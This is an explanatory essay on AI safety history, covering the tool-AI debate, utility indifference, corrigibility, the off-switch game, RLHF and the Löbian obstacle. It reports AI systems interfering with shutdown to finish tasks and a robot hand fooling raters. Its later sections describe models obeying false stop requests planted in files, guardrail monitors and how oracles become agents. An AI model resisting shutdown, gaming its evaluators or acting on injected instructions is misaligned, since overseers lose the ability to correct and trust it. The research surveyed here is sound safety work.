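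Tallinn put the probability of people dying in an AI disaster "in double digits" and compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei thought the comparison assumed too much. There might be no bomb, or it might look quite different from what anyone expected, and trying to defuse it might set it off. He also suggested that within a few years a company such as Google or Facebook could develop something that changed everyone's ideas about intelligent systems.

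Karnofsky objected, more specifically, that if a computer can calculate what the world will look like after each possible action, its designers can have it report the results and do nothing else. Tallinn answered that the calculation could do harm. A powerful system might take over more and more hardware to answer a question, much as people have wiped out species as a side effect of other activities. As a test, he later proposed that anyone with a seemingly safe oracle should say what it would do if asked a really hard question, such as a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and what mechanism would prevent side effects.

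Two days after the call, Karnofsky pointed out that computers surpassed people at arithmetic practically overnight without rewriting their own code. Programmers gave them a procedure that people already understood, and the machines carried it out faster. If researchers came to understand prediction equally well, they could give computers a procedure for that too. Tallinn admitted he had not considered this, and the next day he offered three scenarios.

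In one of Tallinn's three scenarios, the oracle is too weak to predict what changes to its own code and hardware would do. Tallinn thought such a system would be no more powerful than its creators, so he did not count it as a sudden takeoff. In another, the oracle predicts those effects better than its developers can, makes the changes and grows more powerful each time. In the third, the oracle could improve itself but doesn't, because it lacks the drive or a safeguard prevents it. Tallinn considered this last scenario unstable because anyone could connect the oracle to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal, which would repeatedly query it for the best next step and carry out that step. He also thought runaway improvement was more likely, because a superintelligent program is easier to build with help from its own early versions.

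Karnofsky then named his proposal "tool AI" and compared it to Google Maps, which suggests a route and lets the driver inspect it, add conditions and ask again, but doesn't drive the car. He argued that an AI could handle any goal in the same way. On 18 May he set out the program in a few lines of pseudocode, an informal sketch of computer code. The program works out what the user wants and turns it into a score for possible outcomes. It then uses a prediction function and a fixed body of data to forecast the result of each action on a fixed list, and scores each forecast. Finally, it displays the highest-scoring action, broken down into steps that the user can examine. Only the prediction function would need abilities beyond those of existing people and computers.

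To turn the sketched program into an agent, Tallinn's master program only has to carry out the best action instead of displaying it, then return to the start. Using the categories from Bostrom's forthcoming book, Tallinn asked whether Karnofsky agreed that this was rather trivial. *Superintelligence 15*, from the same reading group, lists the categories as oracles, genies (which fulfil a single command), sovereigns (which have an open-ended mandate to act) and tools. Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely", because a program that can only send data might accomplish less than a well-funded person with a body.

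Tallinn also worried about what might happen inside the prediction function, which he called a rug that all the potential issues were swept under. Karnofsky saw the function as only a formula that turned data into forecasts. Bostrom later raised a related concern about tools, which a participant in *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs* summarised as the claim that a strong enough search is more or less a goal. A separate comment in the same discussion defends tools as more transparent, since someone who runs a general-purpose problem-solving program can be fairly sure that no agent will emerge from it. That may well be true of a program whose workings people can inspect, but a powerful search could still recommend a plan whose harmful effects the user fails to notice before carrying it out. Nobody can check a thousand-step plan from a superintelligence the way a driver can check a suggested route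 against roads he knows.

On 25 May Tallinn argued that groups with rival oracles would feel enormous pressure to improve the predictions and to reduce the time each oracle spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed but did not think this mattered much. He thought the first unscrupulous owner would probably use an oracle to design superweapons and take control of the world, without needing to let it modify itself. Even a greedy owner, he thought, would be afraid to set loose a system he could not control. Both men regarded a Google Maps AI as dangerous in the wrong hands, but Karnofsky thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who accepted checks on his power.

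Tallinn and Karnofsky also disagreed about whether developers would use an early AI to write its successor. Tallinn observed that software teams are always looking for programming talent. Karnofsky expected developers to ask the AI for suggestions and weigh them, as a driver weighs a suggested route, without giving it open-ended authority. He also doubted that the AI could improve much on human thinking, which had taken millions of years of trial and error to develop. Tallinn replied that evolution had worked with poor materials and selected for gene survival rather than clear thought.

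On 24 June Tallinn tried to quantify the disagreement. He and Karnofsky had agreed to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system better than the best human teams at every intellectual task. As Tallinn understood it, Karnofsky gave a probability of at least 99% that three claims were all true: the first AGI would be a Google Maps AI, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but might be close enough. Tallinn put the probability below 10% because so many conditions had to hold, and probably below 1% once he considered the other evidence. If the three claims were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 99.7% to give a combined probability of 99%, while 46% each would give just under 10%.

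Karnofsky replied, fairly, that anyone can make a prediction look unlikely by breaking it into many conditions. He thought the usefulness of the institute's work depended on a long chain of doubtful assumptions. He added that the 99% did not describe his view of the future as a whole. He thought narrower AI systems would most likely make the institute's work obsolete before anyone built an AGI, and he saw a strong possibility that the whole discussion would look silly in 50 years. When Tallinn gave at least a 10% chance of AGI within two decades, Karnofsky said this did not sound unreasonable.

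### How their expectations turned out

Nobody has built an AGI as the two men defined it, so their forecasts have been tested only on its forerunners. Karnofsky was largely right about the form these took when they reached the public. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, continued whatever text a user gave it, and ChatGPT answered questions in a chat window from November 2022. Neither was created by rewriting its own source code. The dangerous calculation that Tallinn described has not appeared in these models either. A language model performs a set amount of arithmetic for each word it produces, and it does not try to acquire more hardware when a question is hard. Manipulative answers, which Tallinn had also listed as a possible side effect, have been a more realistic worry. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much.

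Karnofsky underestimated how tempting it would be to connect AI systems to tools. He had written that connecting Google Maps to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI announced plug-ins that connected it to outside services. In the same month a programmer released Auto-GPT, a small program that prompted GPT-4 for the next step towards a goal, carried it out, fed back the result and repeated the process. This was almost exactly the master program Tallinn had described. Early versions often repeated the same steps and achieved little, but companies soon began to train models on long tasks with tools, rewarding them when they succeeded. This training put some of the pursuit of a goal into the model itself, as well as the loop around it, which neither man had described in 2011.

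Tallinn's expectations about programming and competition have also held up well. AI companies now use their models to write much of their own code, as the section on successors describes, and they compete to sell agents that can work longer without waiting for a person. Karnofsky thought fear would restrain developers, but many worried more about falling behind. The agents also seemed safe enough to release because they were still far less capable than the systems the two men had in mind. Some agents have since broken out of test environments, as the same section describes.

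Karnofsky expected that people would first have to understand and formalise intelligence, and that prediction has fared badly. Developers trained networks on huge amounts of text and got general abilities that they still can't fully explain. This makes it harder to accept his picture of the prediction function as a formula that people have written and understood. But Tallinn expected the self-improving oracle to come before the restrained one, and the order was closer to the reverse. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and the resulting systems didn't fit Karnofsky's or Tallinn's sketch very well. Amodei's vaguer remarks look good in hindsight. By 2025 Karnofsky was working for Amodei's company, Anthropic.

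### Bengio's Scientist AI

A current successor to the oracle is the "Scientist AI" of Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal and one of the pioneers of deep learning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, presents the design as a research plan, not a finished system. Later that year Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation, to develop it. Tallinn was among the donors.

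The Scientist AI proposal starts from the premise that present training methods teach models to imitate people or to please them. People have goals and sometimes deceive one another, so a good imitation may do the same. A Scientist AI would instead try to explain what it observes. It has two parts. The world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and the other part answers questions by weighing those theories by how well the evidence supports them. If two theories fit equally well and only one predicts that a new drug is dangerous, the system should report the risk instead of assuming that the more convenient theory is true.

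Bengio and his colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, the means to act and having goals. They propose keeping the intelligence and restricting the other two. They also argue that a question about probability has one correct answer, given the data and the starting assumptions, so training with more computation should bring the system closer to that answer and leave it less room for aims of its own. This answers Tallinn's worry about the prediction function better than Karnofsky did in 2011, but it depends on whether a practical network, which can only approximate the ideal calculation, has the same property. Forecasts that influence their own outcome also need separate treatment, because two different answers about the shaky bank could each turn out to be correct.

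Tallinn's objection to Karnofsky would apply even to a perfect Scientist AI. Its owner could ask which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out the answer and repeat. The better the system predicts, the more capable the resulting agent would be. The design of a question-answerer cannot prevent this if the owner controls the computer and is free to write the loop. Protection has to come from other measures, such as restricting who may use the system and which questions it will answer.

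Bengio's group also proposes using the Scientist AI as a guardrail for AI agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause serious harm and block the action if that probability is too high. The limit would have to be very strict for an agent that acts often. If each action carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, a million actions would have a 63% chance of causing at least one. A stricter limit would block more harmless actions, and companies would be tempted to relax it for the same reason Bostrom expected them to disable their tripwires. The guardrail would also have to understand the plans of an agent that might be as capable as itself, and do so quickly enough that people would be willing to wait.

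## 2010 to 2019: systems that accept being switched off

A system restrained by boxes and guardrails may still have a reason to get past them. The alternative is to build a system that has no reason to resist being switched off. Tallinn said in Popular Science that the AI has to "assign equal value" to a world where it exists and a world where it doesn't. It should not prefer to be off, because it might then shut itself down and never do its job.

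In 2010, Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician and philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out a way to design an AI system that would neither resist nor seek being switched off. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had given the institute more than $310,000 by 2018.

### Compensation for being shut down

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI wired to explosives, with a person in the room who has a finger on the detonator. An AI that wanted to rebel would first have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, and Armstrong thought this would barely delay a very intelligent one. He wanted the AI not to care whether the explosives went off. To give destruction the same value as a successful rebellion, designers would have to know how much the AI valued rebellion, and if they knew that, they could simply make rebellion worthless to it.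 Armstrong therefore looked for a correction that would work even if nobody understood the AI's goals.

Suppose that at some moment the AI expects a score of 80 if it carries on and 10 if the charge goes off, and that the charge goes off with probability p. Its expected score is 80(1 − p) + 10p, or 80 − 70p, so it gains by making p smaller. Armstrong's correction adds the difference between the two averages, here 70, to every outcome in which the charge goes off. The expected score becomes 80(1 − p) + 80p, which is 80 whatever the value of p. In general, if u is the original score of an outcome in which the charge goes off, U₁ the average over such outcomes and U₀ the average over the rest, the new score is u − U₁ + U₀. The averages depend on what has happened so far, so if the score the AI expects from carrying on rises from 80 to 200, the correction rises from 70 to 190.

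An AI with this *utility indifference* could still rebel, but Armstrong claimed that it would probably not bother to seize the detonator first, because the extra step would complicate its plan and gain it nothing. He also wanted the explosion to depend on something like a quantum measurement, so that the AI could not change the probability. The method requires sorting all possible futures into groups, which people can't do. The AI would be better at it, but Armstrong thought it could be dangerous to leave the job to the system that the correction is supposed to control.

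### Five conditions, and the ones indifference fails

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, 2015) defines an AI system as *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite the usual incentives to resist. A corrigible system lets its programmers change it or turn it off, and preferably helps them. It does not deceive or manipulate them, it repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and it keeps itself correctable as it changes.

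The 2015 paper "Corrigibility" examined the simplest case, an agent with a shutdown button, and set five conditions for the agent's goal. The goal must make the agent shut down when somebody presses the button. It must give the agent no incentive to prevent a press, and none to cause one. It must also lead the agent to build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its ordinary work.

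A fixed reward for shutting down does not meet these conditions. If the reward is worth less than the work, the agent will accept some loss to stop people from pressing the button. If it is worth more, the agent will try to get the button pressed, and if it cannot reach the button, it might do something harmful so that the programmers press it. Even a reward that exactly matches the value of the work will stop matching it when the agent's prospects change.

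Armstrong's compensation adjusts itself. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, an agent that takes action *a* and is then shut down receives its score for shutting down plus a correction:

f(*a*) = (expected score from ordinary work if nobody presses the button) − (expected score for shutting down if somebody does)

Both expectations assume that the agent has taken action *a*. The correction replaces the value the agent expected from shutdown with the value it expected from carrying on. Such an agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, and it won't give up anything merely to make a press more or less likely. Before the press, it behaves exactly like an agent that is certain nobody will ever press the button.

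That certainty has a bad consequence for anything the agent builds. Suppose it is writing the software for heavy machinery on a building site, and that making the machines respond to the shutdown button would take an extra hour. If the agent skips this and somebody presses the button, the machines keep moving and the shutdown score falls by, say, 1,000. But the correction then rises by 1,000, so the agent has lost nothing and saved an hour. It won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stoppable, which violates the condition on what it builds. (The next section asks whether a successor can inherit the property at all.)

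Indifference also fails the two conditions about preventing and causing a press, though less obviously. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the average over the unpressed cases is 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 in the pressed cases too. The agent therefore builds the arm. Similarly, if an accountant's severance pay equaled her average earnings in the years when nobody fired her, she would have reason to get herself fired in every bad year.

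By the same logic, the agent would remove an arm that pressed the button when the coin landed heads. This is worrying if the programmers would switch the agent off when it got something it valued very highly, because the agent would then have a reason to change their minds. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical presses might solve the problem with the coin. They were less hopeful about solving the problem with the machinery, because indifference depends on compensating the agent for whatever shutdown destroys.

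They also rejected the obvious alternative of adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because an agent that still has an incentive to resist would search for a way the penalties don't cover. They compared adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a cooling element.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, extended the idea to agents that learn their values from people. Such an agent may try to manipulate the learning process, because it judges its future values by its current ones. Armstrong gave an example of an indifferent agent that avoids this. Soares and colleagues wrote that his version of indifference also avoids the fault in the machinery example, but still makes agents act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

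### A machine that does not know what people want

Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley, started instead from the idea that if a machine is trying to give people what they want but is unsure what that is, it can learn something useful when a person reaches for the off switch.

The group built on *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine watches someone act and works out what reward the person is pursuing. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a robot that learns from watching its owner in the morning that she wants coffee should aim to get her coffee, not to have coffee itself. They also object that someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, since she never shows the robot where she keeps the spare beans.

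"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a game with two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what it is. The human therefore benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, although nobody has programmed either as a goal.

In one example, a human makes two items, each either a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose each paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and each staple 0.51. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects her to act this way concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each and the robot understands this as a lesson, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 from the robot's.

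Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues started from Wiener's warning about putting the wrong purpose into a machine. They proposed designing machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along", without putting in a specific purpose at all. The game assumes that the human knows exactly what she wants, which most people don't.

### The off-switch game

The same four researchers applied the idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which they presented at a conference the following year. The robot in the game can carry out an action without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

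Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to its action being worth +10 to the human, and 0.4 to its being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits and lets a human who never makes mistakes decide, the good action goes ahead and the bad one does not, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot has an incentive to leave the switch working because the human will use it only when that is better for her, and the robot's only goal is to do what is better for her.

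Suppose the human makes the wrong decision at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e, which adds 6(1 − e) to the expected value of waiting. A bad one goes ahead with probability e, which subtracts 4e, so waiting is worth 6 − 10e. At an error rate of 0.4 this equals 2, the value of acting at once, and above that rate the robot does better by ignoring the human.

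If the robot is 90% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 8 and waiting is worth 9 − 10e, so the break-even error rate falls to 0.1. A robot that is 99% sure will wait only for someone who errs less than 1% of the time. In this example, whenever the robot thinks the action is more likely good than bad, the break-even rate equals its estimate of its own chance of being wrong. It defers to people exactly when it considers them more reliable than itself, so it has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident.

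Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a more realistic model, in which people rarely make mistakes when a lot is at stake. This result is sometimes the right one, as in their example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer its passenger an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Tobias Wängberg and colleagues, extended the result to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error.

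Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible about what its owner wants. If the robot is more uncertain than the evidence warrants, it waits when it should act and does less for its owner, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose between. The model also assumes that the robot can learn what its owner wants only from her decision about the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

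Russell brought the argument to a wider public in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He proposed that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. He wrote that such machines "will allow themselves to be switched off" (quoted in *The Law of Stop*, 2026).

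### Carey's objection

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objected that this reasoning depends on the programmers setting up the machine's uncertainty correctly. He constructed scenarios in which a mistake the programmers make in describing the possible rewards removes the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

For example, using the numbers above, suppose the action really has a 60% chance of being good, but a programming error makes the robot 99% sure of it, and the human errs 5% of the time. The robot acts at once, which has an expected value of 2, although waiting would have had an expected value of 5.5. The error that makes correction necessary also removes the robot's reason to accept it. Carey wanted systems whose obedience depends on less, for instance on one small module that engineers have verified, rather than on everything the machine believes about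 human preferences.

Russell's answer is that designers should not rule out any preferences that people might turn out to have, because a system that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability can never come to accept something it began by treating as impossible. This addresses the worst version of Carey's objection, in which the machine has ruled out people's true preferences from the start. It helps less when the machine gives those preferences far too low a probability, since it may then need a lot of evidence before it hesitates. Somebody also has to check that the initial range of possibilities is wide enough, which is a much larger job than verifying a module.

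Yudkowsky's institute has a related objection, which it calls the problem of fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned everything it can from people, it gains nothing by deferring to them. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour. Defenders of Russell's approach reply that a machine that knew what people wanted would sometimes be right to overrule them, as the car overrules the toddler. That is true, but people could not easily tell such a machine from one that was confidently wrong, and they want an off switch for the one that is wrong.

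*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that is already trying to satisfy a human's preferences. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI will do this.

### How companies teach aims in practice

AI companies adopted *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) instead of building either kind of machine. RLHF trains a model towards answers that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that it could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in code. People watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one, and about 900 choices were enough.

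Developers usually begin by training a language model to imitate good answers that people have written. The model then produces several answers to the same request, and raters say which they prefer. The developers use these comparisons to train a second network, the *reward model*, to score each answer. They assume that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores and e is about 2.718. If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater will choose A, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The developers adjust the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before.

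The method made models far more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. But the raters' approval is only a stand-in for what people want. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the raters to have succeeded.

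RLHF learns from people, as Russell wanted, but it omits the part of his design meant to keep the off switch working. The reward model gives each answer a single score, and the method does not require the finished language model to keep track of what else people might want or to calculate whether it should wait for them. The off-switch game therefore does not explain why such a model might accept correction.

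Developers can reward a model for stopping when told to. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Christiano's argument that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could plausibly make corrigibility a stable attractor, a disposition that further training tends to strengthen. This is probably the most practical of the proposals, since it needs no formula for human values. Its weakness is that developers can reward deference only in situations they create in training, but they need it most in situations training did not cover, perhaps because the model has since become more capable.

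### What behaviour cannot settle

Both Russell's proposal and RLHF are attempts to infer what people value from what they do. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues had already noted that many different rewards usually fit the same behaviour. In *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that the problem is more fundamental when people make mistakes.

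A man who says he wants to lose weight but eats a doughnut every morning may value his health and have weak self-control. Or he may value doughnuts more than his health and be acting perfectly rationally, in which case he just likes saying that he wants to lose weight. In principle, he might even hate doughnuts and be so irrational that he always does the opposite of what he wants. Each explanation combines a set of values with a way of turning values into actions, and all three predict the same behavior. Watching him for another year would not show which is right, because each could be adjusted to fit whatever he did next.

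When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this preference does not single out the right explanation of a person's behaviour. "He wants whatever he does" is about as simple as an explanation can be, and a true account of his values and all his weaknesses is likely to be more complicated. To learn what he values, a machine therefore needs assumptions about which actions count as mistakes, and it can't get them from behaviour alone.

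RLHF makes such an assumption by treating a rater's choices as a noisy sign of which answer is better. If raters consistently prefer confident answers, the comparisons don't reveal whether they value confidence or mistake it for accuracy, and the reward model scores confidence higher in either case. People can supply some of the missing assumptions, for instance by saying in advance that they want accuracy, and humans understand one another fairly well. So the result rules out learning human values from observation and a preference for simplicity alone, but it doesn't show that machines can't learn them.

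Even when people make no mistakes, their goals can be hard to infer from their actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses cases in which every action that suits one goal also suits another. A guest who wants tea must fill the kettle, while a guest who wants any hot drink could fill the kettle, start the coffee machine or warm some milk. If a robot initially considers both goals equally likely and sees a guest fill the kettle, it should be 75% sure that she wants tea, assuming that a guest with several suitable actions picks one at random. Seeing her fill the kettle can't make it more certain than that, however rational it believes her to be. A guest who knows that the robot is watching could tell it what she wants, which is one reason to let people teach robots their goals.

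### Newer designs for a stoppable agent

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, now at the National University of Singapore, has refocused the question on the shutdown button. According to *The Law of Stop*, he proved three theorems showing that agents satisfying seemingly modest conditions of rational choice will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. He concluded that designers should look for a condition they can drop.

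Thornley drops the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. He proposes agents that have preferences only between histories in which they run for the same length of time before shutting down. Such an agent has no preference between a longer history and a shorter one. This differs from indifference. Someone indifferent between two jobs will take the one that offers an extra dollar, but someone who can't decide between a career in music and one in law usually won't settle the matter for a dollar.

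Suppose an agent makes paperclips and will shut down after one day or two. If it leaves its shutdown button alone, the two outcomes are equally likely, and it makes 5 paperclips if it runs for one day and 10 if it runs for two. Blocking the button reduces these totals to 4 and 9 but raises the chance of a second day to 99%. An ordinary agent that maximises paperclips blocks the button because doing so raises its average output from 7.5 to 8.95. Thornley's agent ignores how likely each length is and compares only outcomes of the same length. It has no reason to block the button, since leaving it alone yields 5 paperclips rather than 4 over one day, and 10 rather than 9 over two. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple simulated agents along these lines by lowering the reward for repeatedly choosing the same length, and in 2026 he and others extended the work to language models.

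*Corrigibility Transformation* objects that such an agent may perform worse and still not be fully corrigible. Because the agent ignores probabilities, it treats a tiny chance of continuing to run after a shutdown command as guaranteed. It could then spend effort preparing for a future that will almost certainly not happen.

Other designs keep complete preferences and rank safety above the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims that an agent that maximises a single reward function cannot meet all five of the 2015 conditions in every environment of a broad class. It proposes several rewards in strict order, so that the agent considers its task only after satisfying the safety rewards. Alessio Benavoli and two colleagues likewise argued in December 2025 that obeying a shutdown command must count for infinitely more than any task. Strict ranking prevents the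 trade-off in the machinery example, where saving an hour outweighed the ability to stop. But Soares and colleagues had warned in 2015 that an agent told to protect its shutdown above all else might spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson deliberately violate the condition that an AI should not want its off button pressed. They suggest giving an AI the final goal of being shut down and letting it earn shutdown by doing its work. An AI that escaped control and reached its off button would then press it and stop, a fairly harmless failure. An AI that could not reach the button might threaten or harm people until they pressed it, as Soares and colleagues feared, though Goldstein and Robinson think this risk is less serious than it sounds. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer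 made a similar proposal in 2026.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about what a good design should do. Thornley wants agents that shut down when somebody presses the button and don't try to prevent or cause a press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) would let an agent encourage its own shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe, and would require obedience only in specified circumstances. That accommodates the case of the toddler in the car, but someone has to specify the circumstances, and the agent has to recognise them.

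### Telling language models to stop

By 2025 researchers could test how real systems respond to being shut down. Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit in California, gave language models a series of simple problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. Several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown to complete the task, even when instructed to allow it. In one condition this happened in 97% of runs. The rate depended heavily on how the instructions described the shutdown and where they appeared.

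Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. They found that the models they tested stopped interfering with shutdown once the instructions clearly gave it priority over the task. This behavior fits overeagerness to finish the task better than a wish to survive. The finding is only partly reassuring, because the original argument about fetching coffee never depended on a wish to survive, and operators won't always phrase instructions perfectly.

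In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley (2026), tested seven models on a much wider range of tasks. They took recordings of AI agents at work and inserted requests to stop. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature to confirm that it came from the authorised operator. The researchers used 50 tasks from each of three collections of programming work, six reasons for stopping, and ten points in each recording at which to insert the request, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models.

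The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on the first collection, SWE-bench Verified, and in 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, which consists of tasks at a computer's command line. On SWE-chat, a set of real conversations between software developers and AI agents, the figure was 1.4%. The researchers also ran the two benchmarks without any signature or trusted operator. In a separate test, they hid 32 false requests to stop in files and data that the models read during their work, so that the right response was to carry on. These are the results for Terminal-Bench:

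| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Obeyed a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

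Theorists in the 2010s assumed that whoever pressed the off switch was authorized to do so. A model that obeys every message telling it to stop is easy for its operator to control, but also easy for a stranger to sabotage. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 stopped for every request when it could check the signature. Without a signature, it carried on in almost a quarter of the tests and obeyed only one of the false requests, as one might expect of a cautious agent that can't tell who sent a request. The two conditions also differed in other ways, such as the number of points tested in each recording, so the signature may not explain the whole gap.

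Doubt about the sender does not explain every failure to stop. The model failed to stop in a little under 1% of all SWE-chat tests, and in 61% of those failures it had already asked for a check and learned that the request was genuine.

Another language model sorted the reasons that the models gave for carrying on. In 39% of the failures on Terminal-Bench, the model remarked that the request looked suspicious, and most of these cases were from Qwen. In 22%, the model put the task first. Some failures looked more like misunderstandings. When Kimi was asked to stop because it had used 95% of its budget, it decided to hurry and finish the repair before the budget ran out. On SWE-bench, the models gave no explanation in about half the failures. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may differ from what caused its behaviour.

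A model might behave better because it realises that it is being tested. The researchers asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. Their estimates averaged 0.95 or higher for the two benchmarks and 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to their average of 0.81 for transcripts of real use. This makes the low failure rates on SWE-chat harder to attribute to the tested models recognising a test, though the estimates are only indirect evidence of what those models noticed.

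Biyani and colleagues tested only what a model does after it receives a shutdown request. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would have had a perfect record. The models were also pursuing tasks that people had just given them, so the results don't show how a model would respond if it had acquired its own goal in training and expected shutdown to keep it from achieving that goal.

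## 2013 to 2026: what can be proved about a system smarter than its designers

An agent that lets people switch it off can still be dangerous if it builds agents that don't. Soares and colleagues required such an agent to build only successors that obey shutdown commands, so it has to tell which ones will obey. Tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to set up, and a more capable successor will meet others. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. Euclid, for example, proved that there are infinitely many prime numbers, although nobody could list them all.

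### Trusting a player whose moves nobody can foresee

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not have predicted its moves, since anyone able to do that could have played as well as it did. But as the online article *Vingean reflection* points out, they knew how the program searched through possible continuations, and could conclude from this that it was trying to win and was good at it.

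A system that designs a smarter successor is in the same position as Deep Blue's programmers. *New report* (2015), an announcement from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises work on this problem by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. They start from the *Vingean principle*, named after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. The principle is that a self-improving agent has to reason about its successors abstractly, because if it could predict their actions in detail, it would already be as smart as they are.

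Fallenstein and Soares thought the usual model of a rational agent, which picks the action with the highest expected utility, does not reflect this principle. They preferred to study agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. They doubted any real system would act on proofs alone, but considered proofs the best available model of abstract reasoning.

### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, that an agent of this kind has trouble approving even a close copy of itself. The title refers to a line of similar agents that repeats like tiles across a floor. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) explained the difficulty using a simple design in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*.

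Their agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing. A clever component that nobody fully trusts suggests a different action and supplies a proof that its expected result is at least as good as the fallback's. If a simple checker finds the proof valid, the agent takes the suggested action. Otherwise it takes the fallback. All the proofs use one theory, T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. T might be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics.

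People can easily see why this agent should do no worse than its fallback. It takes another action only when T proves that the action is at least as good, and people believe that whatever T proves is true. Suppose the agent considers building a successor with the same design and a better source of suggestions. To approve the successor by the same argument, the agent has to write that argument as a proof in T.

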